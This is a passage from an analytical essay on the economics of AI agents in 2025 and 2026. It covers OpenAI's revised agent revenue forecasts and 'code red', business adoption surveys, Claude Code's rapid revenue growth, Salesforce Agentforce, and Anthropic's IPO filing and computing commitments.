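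Agents were known to struggle with online shopping, one of their obvious uses, before the launch. In April 2025 the founder of an e-commerce software company told The Information that agents made up prices when a shop kept the real ones in certain drop-down menus.

OpenAI responded by moving toward specialized agents such as Shopping Research, essentially a version of deep research for choosing products. The Decoder argues that people understand what such a tool is for, and that it is more reliable because its developers have fewer features to fit in. The Decoder also calls the change an admission that models weren't yet good at generalizing from one kind of task to another. That is a fair reading, and it supports the capability explanation. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make a general agent succeed and hundreds of millions of people to offer one to, but it couldn't get most of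 its subscribers to keep using the one it built.

### The halved forecast

By September, about two months after the launch, OpenAI had cut its forecast of agent revenue for 2025 by half, to $1.4 billion. The table compares the forecasts it gave investors early in the year with the new ones. The new forecasts come from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, except for the 2025 figure, where The Information's is more exact.

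| Year | Agents, early 2025 forecast | Share of total | Agents, September forecast | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3 billion | 23% | $1.4 billion | 11% |
| 2026 | $6 billion | 21% | $3 billion | 10% |
| 2027 | $10 billion | 19% | $7 billion | 12% |
| 2028 | $18 billion | 21% | $15 billion | 15% |
| 2029 | $29 billion | 23% | $25 billion | 17% |

OpenAI cut its agent revenue forecasts for the nearest years by about half, but its forecast for 2029 by only a seventh. In the old forecast, agent revenue grew about 76% a year, the same rate as the company's total revenue. In the new one, agent revenue had to grow by an average of about 106% a year, while total revenue grew by about 83%. OpenAI responded to the disappointing start by predicting faster growth later, which suggests that it saw agents as delayed rather than as a mistake. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling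 API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* puts the whole reduction at $26 billion. The years in the table account for about $15 billion of that, and much of the rest was presumably in 2030.

Some of the reduction may only be a change in bookkeeping. EMARKETER mentions that OpenAI might build agents into ChatGPT instead of selling them separately, and ChatGPT Agent already worked that way. If a person pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and sometimes uses the agent, OpenAI could count the fee as ChatGPT revenue, agent revenue or some of each. OpenAI raised its forecast for ChatGPT's 2025 revenue by about $2 billion, slightly more than it cut from its forecast for agents. But it raised ChatGPT's 2029 forecast by $20 billion and cut the agents' by only $4 billion, so moving revenue between categories can't explain most of ChatGPT's increase.

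It is also unclear what made up the remaining $1.4 billion. Four million people paying $20 a month for a full year would bring in $960 million, but ChatGPT Agent had that many users only briefly, and most of them must have been paying for ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI was presumably also counting sales to businesses, or a share of its $200 subscriptions. The figure is a forecast, and OpenAI has not said how much agents actually earned.

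After OpenAI lowered its agent revenue forecasts for every year, several investors were still prepared in September to buy shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion in August, according to The Decoder. The valuation had risen by two-thirds, but the forecast of total revenue for 2029 had risen by only 16%, to $145 billion, so investors were willing to pay more for each dollar of expected revenue. This is the best evidence against the claim that the valuation depended on agents.

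OpenAI's total revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion, about $100 million more than it had forecast, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. But its gross margin was 33% instead of the 46% it had aimed for, because demand for ChatGPT and the API was higher than expected and it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice.

These forecasts are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted investors to expect than of what it would earn. Early in 2025 the company expected to burn a total of $34 billion over the five years to 2029. It raised that estimate to about $115 billion by September and about $226 billion by early 2026, yet each time it predicted a surplus of around $40 billion for 2030. The short-seller Jim Chanos suggested that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses", and Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised the company in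 2026 to stop giving investors long-range forecasts. The forecasts suggest that OpenAI wanted investors to expect a large chatbot business, with agents as a smaller addition.

### The code red

On December 1, 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and the new model had beaten OpenAI's on several benchmarks. Gemini's user numbers had also risen sharply. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

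Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the chatbot was to become faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. It lists the delayed projects as advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

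OpenAI put some of its agents aside when Google threatened ChatGPT, the product that paid for the rest of the company. A simple version of the commercial explanation, in which competition pushes developers to build agents, would have predicted that OpenAI would work on them harder. The reason it didn't is fairly obvious from the revenue. OpenAI expected about $10 billion from ChatGPT in 2025 and $1.4 billion from agents, so losing a seventh of ChatGPT's revenue would have cost it as much as losing the whole agent business.

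Altman's memo also delayed advertising, so it was not a judgment on agents alone. Advertising needs no new ability from the models and was one of the most likely ways to earn money from free users. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) notes that ads could drive people to other chatbots. OpenAI was temporarily giving up several kinds of new revenue to avoid losing users. The advertising delay was short, and OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026.

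Some of the work on ChatGPT would also have helped agents. Altman asked for speed and reliability, both of which ChatGPT Agent lacked. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that he also told staff a new reasoning model was coming the following week, and a better reasoning model usually makes a better agent. So we can assume that the memo delayed some products, but not that it slowed the improvement of OpenAI's agents.

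The limits of agents' capabilities partly explain the delay. If OpenAI's shopping and health agents had already worked well, they would have given people a good reason to stay with ChatGPT, and Altman would have had little cause to delay them. But he was responding to lost ground against a rival, not to a test of what agents could do. It seems that the models' limits had kept agents a small business, and that commercial pressure then led OpenAI to protect its larger business, ChatGPT.

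The direction of commercial pressure therefore depends on which products a company's customers might switch to. In the consumer market they could switch to Gemini, another chatbot, and OpenAI worked on its chatbot. Among programmers and businesses the rival was Anthropic, whose gains contributed to OpenAI missing several monthly sales targets in early 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Those customers were leaving for a coding agent, and OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, was not among the projects that Altman reportedly delayed.

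## 2025: what businesses bought

By the time of the code red, businesses were spending heavily on agents that write software. They had bought much less of other kinds, although they had told pollsters all year that they were interested. Whether business demand led developers to build agents, or developers persuaded businesses to buy them, therefore depends on the evidence one uses. An executive can express interest to a pollster without spending anything. A pilot project, in which a company tries a product on a small scale, costs a little and often comes out of a budget for experiments. Regular spending is the best evidence of demand, but it comes only after developers have decided what to build.

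### What businesses told pollsters

In January 2025, the month Operator came out, the research firm Gartner polled 3,412 people attending its webinars. About 19% said their organization had made significant investments in agents, and another 42% reported conservative ones. The rest had invested nothing, were waiting or weren't sure.

It is hard to know what the 61% had bought, since few agents were on sale yet. Gartner (2025) offered a partial explanation that June when it accused sellers of "agent washing", or renaming existing chatbots, assistants and automation tools as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, but didn't explain how it counted them. People who attend a technology webinar are also likely to be keener on technology than their colleagues.

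In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that most projects were early experiments "mostly driven by hype". The prediction became one of the most repeated numbers about agents, but nobody can check it yet. If it is right, up to 60% of the projects will survive, which would be a decent result for early experiments. Gartner also expected a third of business software to include agents by 2028. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy technology and companies that make it, so it benefits when customers find the market important and confusing.

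McKinsey, a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI, had a better sample for *The state of AI in 2025*, which surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries that June and July. About 23% said their organization was expanding its use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs was experimenting. But no more than 10% reported expanding use in any single department, such as IT or marketing, so most companies that said they were using agents were using them in only a small part of the business.

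These surveys show that many companies wanted to be seen investing in agents, but they are weaker evidence that companies had a job in mind for an agent. Verma thought many of the projects didn't need one.

### What happened to the pilots

In July 2025, *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, claimed that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on it. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses collected from senior managers at conferences, and a review of more than 300 AI projects that companies had disclosed.

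Critics objected to the small sample and to the definition of success, which required a measurable financial effect within about six months of the pilot. Many useful software projects would fail that test. The 95% figure also depends on which organizations are counted. According to the report, 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put a tool into regular use. So a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool, and most of the 95% had never run one.

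NANDA also had a stake in the answer, because it develops infrastructure that would let agents find and work with one another. Its report attributed the failures to tools that could not remember or learn from feedback, a problem NANDA expected agents to solve. Still, one of its findings is consistent with what happened to ChatGPT Agent, where people also kept using the tools that were already good enough. General chatbots had done much better than the specialized tools. About 40% of organizations had deployed the chatbots, and employees at most of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work.

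### Claude Code, from side project to $2.5 billion

Claude Code spread in much the same way. Boris Cherny, an engineer, joined Anthropic in September 2024 and built small prototypes to learn the company's API, according to the journalist Gergely Orosz, whose account The Pixel Pioneers reposted as *How Claude Code is built* (2025). One prototype ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. At first it could do little more than report what music Cherny was playing. After talking with Cat Wu, a colleague who was studying how agents use computers, Cherny gave the prototype more control of the machine. Once it could run commands and write code, he began using it every day.

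"There was no master plan," Cherny said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview with him and Wu. He gave the program to a few teammates, then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, and the chart of its daily users went "vertical" for days. Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Dario Amodei asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

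Cherny later said that the early version of Claude Code wrote about 10% of his code, according to WorkOS. By the time of the podcast, a few months after the public release, he and Wu guessed that it was writing about 80% of its own code, with a lot of human review.

Anthropic released Claude Code on February 24, 2025, together with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says the purpose was to learn how developers use Claude for coding, so that Anthropic could improve later models. It also says that in early tests Claude Code completed, in one attempt, tasks that normally take a person 45 minutes or more. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 55 minutes, so the claim was plausible for Claude's better attempts. Claude Code initially had no marketing plan or sales effort, according to *I have not written a single line of code since November*, Station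 F's report of a talk by Cherny.

Nearly all of this comes from Cherny or his employer, and a story about engineers who couldn't stop using a product also advertises it. But the product's design supports the story. It had almost no interface and ran in a terminal, which most office workers have never opened. Cherny told Latent Space that a company wanting the widest appeal in 2025 would have built something like Cursor, a popular code editor with AI built in. His team was building for the models it expected a year later.

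Claude Code began as one engineer's experiment, but Claude's skill at programming was part of a business plan. Coding companies such as Cursor, Cognition and Replit were already testing or building on Claude, and Anthropic wrote in the February announcement that it had trained its new model somewhat less on mathematics and programming competitions and more on tasks that reflect what businesses do. In an interview for *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026), Cherny said Anthropic had deliberately planned to develop strong coding abilities first, then try products on technical customers, and then extend them to everyone else.

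Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in November, or about $83 million a month. Anthropic announced the figure on December 2 along with its purchase of Bun, which makes a programming tool that Claude Code depends on. That was about a seventh of the whole company's run rate in October, as noted in *Anthropic acquires Bun* (Willison, 2025). If revenue grew linearly from zero in May, Claude Code had earned only around $250 million by November, so it was still a small business compared with ChatGPT.

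Claude Code's run rate was over $2.5 billion by February 12, 2026, more than double its level at the start of the year (Anthropic, 2026). This implies that it was at most about $1.25 billion on January 1, so it grew fairly slowly in the last weeks of 2025 and then doubled in six weeks. The most likely cause is Claude Opus 4.5, a much better model that Anthropic released in late November. Programmers had the holidays to try it, although Anthropic also launched more than thirty products and features in January that may have contributed.

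According to the February announcement, enterprise use had "grown to represent" over half of Claude Code's revenue, so its share had earlier been less than half, with the rest coming from individuals and small teams. Business subscriptions quadrupled in those same six weeks. Companies seem to have been following their programmers, who had found the tool first and often paid for it themselves. An executive strategy for agents or a sales force creating demand seems a less likely explanation.

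### A price far below a wage

Wu estimated in the Latent Space interview that Claude Code cost about $6 a day per active user. That is $1,500 a year over 250 working days, compared with $240 for a standard Cursor subscription. Cherny responded to complaints about the cost by saying that engineers are very expensive, and that making one 50% to 70% more productive is "worth a lot". Investors had made the same argument in 2024.

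For an engineer paid $120,000, a 50% gain would be worth $60,000 a year, or 40 times the price of the tool. Anthropic thus compared its price with wages when it spoke to customers but charged about 1% of the wage, far below F-Prime Capital's estimate of 10% to 20% for customer support. The comparison with customer support is not quite fair, because Claude Code in early 2025 helped an engineer without replacing one, so the customer still paid the salary. In Sequoia's terms it was a copilot, even though technically it was an agent.

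OpenAI's planned $10,000-a-month software agent would have cost 80 times as much. The investors had assumed in their forecasts that agents would earn money by taking over whole jobs, but the first agent to earn a lot of money was an inexpensive tool that people used in their own jobs. By 2026 its heaviest users were spending far more than $6 a day, mostly because they were giving it more work.

### Why code sold first

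Automated tests are the best-known reason businesses bought coding agents. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code and get a rough idea within seconds of whether it works. That shortens the checking, which took long enough with ChatGPT Agent to make it poor value for small errands. Developers also used tests to train the models, which made the agents better at coding.

Mistakes in code are also easy to reverse. Programmers use version control, which stores earlier versions of a project, so they can discard a bad change with one command before any customer sees it. Other mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone. Anthropic ran into this problem after it adapted Claude Code for office workers in January 2026 as a product called Cowork. Nolan reports that a user accidentally lost some files and Anthropic then added a protection against deletion.

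Programmers were also well placed to adopt agents. They can install a tool that comes with no interface, they can recognize bad output, and they are used to unfinished software. In many companies they can also choose their own tools, whereas a sales department usually needs someone else to connect an agent to the customer records.

Programmers are also well paid, so the early success of coding agents again fits both the technical and the commercial explanation. Checkable output and reversible mistakes are technical reasons, high wages are a commercial one, and technical buyers are a bit of both. Looking at work that has only one kind of advantage helps separate the explanations.

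Sales is valuable work that is hard to check. By Foundation Capital's count, businesses pay slightly more in sales and marketing salaries than they pay software engineers and data scientists. Yet agents for sales did far less well than agents for code, so the size of the wage bill did not decide which agents did best. In *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures reports that coding makes up $34 billion of the $77.3 billion that businesses spend on AI applications. Menlo attributes the concentration to the ability of agents in coding and chat to act, learn a workflow and verify results, which is essentially the capability explanation.

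Competition mathematics is the opposite case, because it is very easy to check and almost nobody pays for it. Reasoning models learned it first, but Anthropic then shifted some of its training from mathematics to the work of paying customers. Commercial pressure seems to have done little to make agents good at selling, but to have had considerable influence on which trainable skills a developer kept improving.

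AI companies also had a reason to build coding agents for their own use, because they employ a lot of programmers. Wu said the team decided to invest in Claude Code because Anthropic's researchers were all using it and it was "our one lever to make them really productive". A laboratory with no products would also have wanted more productive researchers. Claude Code is therefore some of the better evidence that some agents would have come in 2025 under other incentives, although a company competing with others has commercial reasons to speed up its research.

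### Agentforce

Salesforce had a stronger commercial reason to sell agents than Anthropic did. It has traditionally charged for each person who uses its sales and support software, so it would lose subscriptions if customers replaced those people with another company's agents. In September 2024 it announced its own agent platform, Agentforce, at a price of about $2 for each conversation an agent handled, which let it earn revenue that didn't depend on how many people used its software.

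By December 2025, Agentforce had passed half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue, according to Quartz. This measure is like a run rate but counts only continuing contracts. Salesforce (2025) reported revenue of $10.3 billion for that quarter, so agents brought in a little over 1% of it. In the headline of its results, Salesforce nevertheless credited a record quarter to "Agentforce & Data 360". Data 360 is its system for organizing customers' data. Together the two products accounted for about 3% of revenue, but perhaps a fifth of revenue growth.

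Agentforce kept growing in 2026. Its recurring revenue was about $1.2 billion in the quarter to April and more than $1.5 billion in the quarter to July, according to Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026). But on December 2, Salesforce published results with no figure for Agentforce. Instead, it reported that its AI had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from a restated 4 billion the quarter before. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) says this total covers AI features as well as agents.

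Salesforce has not explained the change in detail. Faisal suggests that agents have become harder to count separately because Salesforce now includes them in ordinary licenses, and quotes Semafor's observation that companies tend to stop reporting a number once it no longer helps them. Salesforce (2026) had already renamed one of its two main revenue categories "Agentforce Apps", saying that agents were now part of every application. These changes make it harder to find out what agents earn, as agent washing does, but they don't fit Gartner's definition of the term because Agentforce is a real product. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives total revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter. If Agentforce was still earning $1.5 billion a year, it made up about 3% of the quarter's revenue.

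Two years after the launch, reports from the market were lukewarm. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* describes an August 2026 survey by the investment bank TD Cowen. The percentages come from Salesforce's partners, which sell and install its software, although TechRadar's headline attributes the findings to customers. One-third of the partners saw strong interest in Agentforce, 56% expected interest later but said customers needed time, and 11% had seen little. The share of partners who met or beat their commercial targets had fallen from 43% to 33% in one quarter.

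The complaints were about the product's maturity and customers' own data. Analysts at KeyBanc, another bank, had also found that companies' data wasn't good enough for agents to use. To answer a question about an order, an agent needs to find the right customer, the order and the current returns policy, but in many companies those records are incomplete or contradict one another. Codebases are in much better condition because a program with contradictory instructions usually fails to run, while no test can catch a support agent quoting last year's policy.

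Recurring revenue that triples in well under a year is hardly a failure, and plenty of businesses did want what Salesforce was selling. But Salesforce went on sale first, had a very large sales force and existing contracts with its customers, and needed agents to succeed. Claude Code had none of these advantages at its release and earned twice as much by the end of 2025. The commercial explanation is good at predicting which companies would try to sell agents in 2025, and much worse at predicting which agents people would buy. (One of Claude Code's customers was Salesforce.)

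### Whether buyers got their money back

Most evidence on returns comes from sellers. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), business users report saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. People are not very good at estimating such time savings. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who used AI tools on some of their tasks and not on others. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower when using them. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, so the result is weak evidence about agents now, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which users estimate their own savings.

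Even when estimates of time saved are accurate, the savings may not show up in a company's accounts. If a company's only accountant saves a sixth of their working time, the company still pays a full salary. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents attributed at least some of their organization's operating profit to AI, and most of those put the share below 5%.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a much better study, which was widely misread. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of 417 American public companies and found no statistically significant relationship between a company's revenue per employee and how heavily its employees used ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, presented this as a sign that nobody knows whether AI helps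 companies make more money.

The result can't show that either way, because the revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, as Forlini's newsletter now states in a correction. The researchers asked whether companies that already earned more per employee later used ChatGPT more, and their estimates were too imprecise to answer even that. Usage was also overwhelmingly chat, so the study is not about agents. Forlini's better question is why OpenAI, which has the usage data, did not look at revenue after adoption. OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors.

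In the study, larger companies and those with more revenue per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. Among the top 5% by revenue, the probability of adoption was almost ten percentage points higher. A simple comparison between companies that use AI and companies that don't would therefore make AI look profitable even if it had no effect.

Repeat purchases are indirect evidence that buyers of coding agents, at least, think they are getting some value from them. But a company may also keep buying because its competitors do. In 2025, businesses had no good measurement of what they got for the money they spent on agents, even those that sold well.

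### When the money arrived

Menlo Ventures publishes the most detailed estimates of what businesses spend on AI. It is also an investor in Anthropic, and its latest report appears on a page that congratulates Anthropic on its stock listing, so it has an interest in showing a large market led by Anthropic. It has also revised its estimate of 2025 spending, from $37 billion that year to $33 billion now. The trend is clear even allowing for errors of that size.

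| Business spending, by Menlo's 2026 estimates | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI in use | $8.5 billion | $33 billion | $177 billion |
| AI developers' own coding agents | not given | $1 billion | $24 billion |
| Other AI coding products | not given | about $3.4 billion | $10 billion |

Coding agents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI made up about 3% of business spending on AI in 2025 and about 14% in 2026. Other agents probably added only a little to the 2025 figure. In Menlo's 2025 survey of 495 American executives who make decisions about AI, only 16% of the AI systems in use at large companies were true agents, which plan, act and adjust to the results.

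Usage data give a similar date. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models (and another of Menlo's investments), traffic from agents tripled in the week after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and overtook traffic from people in early February 2026. OpenAI's business customers changed a little later. Chatterji and colleagues found that chat still produced the overwhelming majority of these customers' output up to March 2026. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that Codex was producing 64% of it by June. Agents write far more text per task than chatbots do, so their share of output exaggerates their share of the work, though not the speed of the change.

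Developers had committed to building agents long before this spending. OpenAI was building software to control a user's device by February 2024 and set itself the goal of a coding agent that November, a year before Claude Code's run rate reached $1 billion. Actual spending on agents can't have caused those decisions, so customers could have influenced them only through what developers expected them to buy.

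For code, that expectation had a solid basis. Businesses were already paying for coding assistants, which suggest lines of code as a programmer types. In Menlo's 2024 survey of 600 IT decision-makers, 51% were adopting them, more than for any other use of generative AI. Before Cherny wrote his prototype, Anthropic was already earning money from companies that built such tools on Claude. A coding agent was a better version of something customers already paid for, so it is fair to say that customer demand drove this market.

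Nobody had comparable evidence of demand for agents that would book restaurants or evaluate sales leads when developers began selling them. Developers had investors' estimates of the wage bill and polls in which most respondents said they were investing in agents, though hardly any agents were available at the time. Demand outside programming began to grow quickly only in 2026. Between February and the summer, the number of people using Codex each week at OpenAI's business customers rose 41-fold in sales departments and 108-fold in legal departments, compared with fivefold in engineering. The sales and legal departments had started with very few users, and OpenAI had built Codex for programmers.

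## 2026: agent revenue, larger commitments and stock listings

Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024, the year it released computer use and Boris Cherny built his first Claude Code prototype. By the third quarter of 2026, it was taking in that much revenue about every two days. Both figures come from its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, which Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, and amended a week later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, also reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, the first year of commercial sales, and $4.6 billion in 2025.

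The expectation of agent revenue could have influenced developers' decisions in 2024, though the revenue earned in 2026 came too late to do so. At least one developer, OpenAI, forecast that agents would earn billions. But a developer can easily abandon a forecast. OpenAI halved its own for 2025, and investors still paid more for its shares. Once agents were earning money, developers had customers to keep, and they signed computing contracts that only make sense if that revenue keeps growing.

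Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure that Nolan cites. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates $80 billion for the end of October in its profile *Anthropic*. On these figures, the run rate's monthly growth was about 39% until May, 18% in June and July, and 7% from August to October.

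The quarterly accounts show the same slowdown. The table combines figures that Sacra and Rijo took from the two versions of the prospectus. Some entries for the first two quarters were calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Computing and infrastructure, as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | 72% | –$1.7 billion |
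| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | 58% | –$0.6 billion |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the third quarter disappointing, although Anthropic's growth of 47% in three months would be extraordinary for almost any other company. He blames mostly the models, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters.

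### How much of the money came from agents

Sacra's breakdown of revenue from the filing is by how customers pay, so it doesn't isolate agents. In the first nine months of 2026, $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, came from usage charges, and the other $6.9 billion came from subscriptions. Usage charges cover Claude Code's work for a company's engineers, but also a simple chatbot on the company's website. Subscriptions cover both chat and agents, and in September Anthropic began merging Cowork, its agent for office work, with ordinary chat. Salesforce and OpenAI had already made chat and agents harder to separate in their own products.

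Other figures give a rough range for the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from agents. In February Claude Code's annual run rate was $2.5 billion, or $625 million a quarter, which is about 13% of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue. That estimate is low because Claude Code was growing quickly and because it leaves out agents that other companies had built on Claude. Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses spent $24 billion on AI developers' own coding agents in 2026 up to September. If Anthropic had received all of that, coding agents would have supplied 72% of its revenue, the high end of the range. But OpenAI's Codex took some of the money. If Anthropic got half, the share would be 36%, again without counting companies such as Cursor that pay Anthropic for the model inside their coding tools.

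Customers' spending also suggests that agents account for a large share of revenue. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Some had given Claude to more employees, but few can have had enough employees to increase their users ninefold. An agent calls the model many times per task, so a customer can spend far more without adding users. Analysts mostly credit coding too. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) attributes Anthropic's lead in making money from AI to Claude Code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes its growth to businesses' demand for Claude's coding abilities.

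Outside programming, the amounts are much smaller. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code. In early 2025, OpenAI had told investors that its cheapest agent for knowledge workers would cost $2,000 a month. Many of these Claude Enterprise users probably use Claude mainly for chat, but the average would be far higher if agents were already doing whole office jobs at close to the price of a wage.

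Another 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts suspect much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times to train another model on the answers. If so, a small part of the boom came from competitors paying to copy Claude.

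### The $30 trillion market

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, counting all the work that AI models could do, was worth more than $30 trillion. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, explained to Nolan that if Claude writes code from start to finish, the market for it is the labor market for programmers. Foundation Capital had calculated its $4.6 trillion estimate the same way two years earlier.

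Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion claim an absurdity because the whole American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. This is not quite fair, since the claim covered more than the United States. World output is about $120 trillion. If roughly half of that goes to workers, $30 trillion would be about half of the world's earnings from work. That is high but not ridiculous as an estimate of what people are paid for work that AI might someday do. It is a poor guide to what Anthropic could charge because, as with the smaller estimate, competition pushes the price of automated work well below the wage.

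In *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, discusses the $30 trillion figure alongside news that Thomson Reuters had built its own model on Alibaba's freely available Qwen to rely less on Claude. Thomson Reuters' technology chief compared using a frontier developer's model to renting a house. Brunicki made a similar point about cheaper models built for particular industries. He thought serious investors would focus more on Anthropic's reported goal of nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of $30 trillion.

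The prospectus includes a more useful measure of how much human work Anthropic has replaced so far. Fried reports that about half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that they spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. For a company with expenses of $10 billion a year, that is under $10 million. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin concluded from such figures that "we are so early". They also mean that two years after investors began valuing agents against payrolls, the customers with the largest payrolls had moved almost none of their payroll spending to Anthropic.

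### How computing contracts create pressure

In its amended prospectus, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The October version left the total blank, so outsiders added up the contracts and reached estimates from $637 billion to roughly $800 billion. The disclosed total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

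Anthropic expects to spend about half of its $895.4 billion in commitments, $447.5 billion, before 2031 and almost all of the rest by 2045, according to Sacra. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. One of Anthropic's largest arrangements, a deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

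Anthropic signed these contracts partly because short-term computing had become expensive. It told investors in the spring to expect a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, but the figure was over $65 billion. Demand was evidently ahead of plan, and in the third quarter Anthropic used $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multiyear contracts. The short-term computing and a $2 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations turned a profit into a loss. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025, when it bought capacity at short notice and missed its gross margin target.

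A simple model shows why a developer in this position contracts for more computing than it is sure to need. Suppose a unit costs *c* under a long contract and *s* at short notice. The developer pays *c* for a contracted unit whether or not it needs it, and saves *s* only if it does. It should therefore keep adding units until the chance of needing the last one has fallen to *c*/*s*. If computing at short notice costs twice as much, that chance is one half, so a sensible developer would expect to have too much capacity about half the time. If running short also loses customers to a rival, it should contract for even more.

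The pressure comes afterward, because the payments are then fixed. Fried points out that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage without a multiyear commitment, while Anthropic's own obligations run for years and include minimum payments however much capacity it uses. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about 1.5% of what Anthropic had committed to spend. If third-quarter revenue had been 10% lower and costs the same, the operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion, four times the actual loss.

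A developer that has already paid for computing capacity gains from almost any paying use of it, because idle capacity earns nothing. Agents are the obvious use, since a long programming task consumes far more computing than a conversation. Contracts for capacity to serve agents therefore give the developer a reason to sell more agents. The developer can also use spare capacity to train new models, but training brings in no money until there is something to sell.

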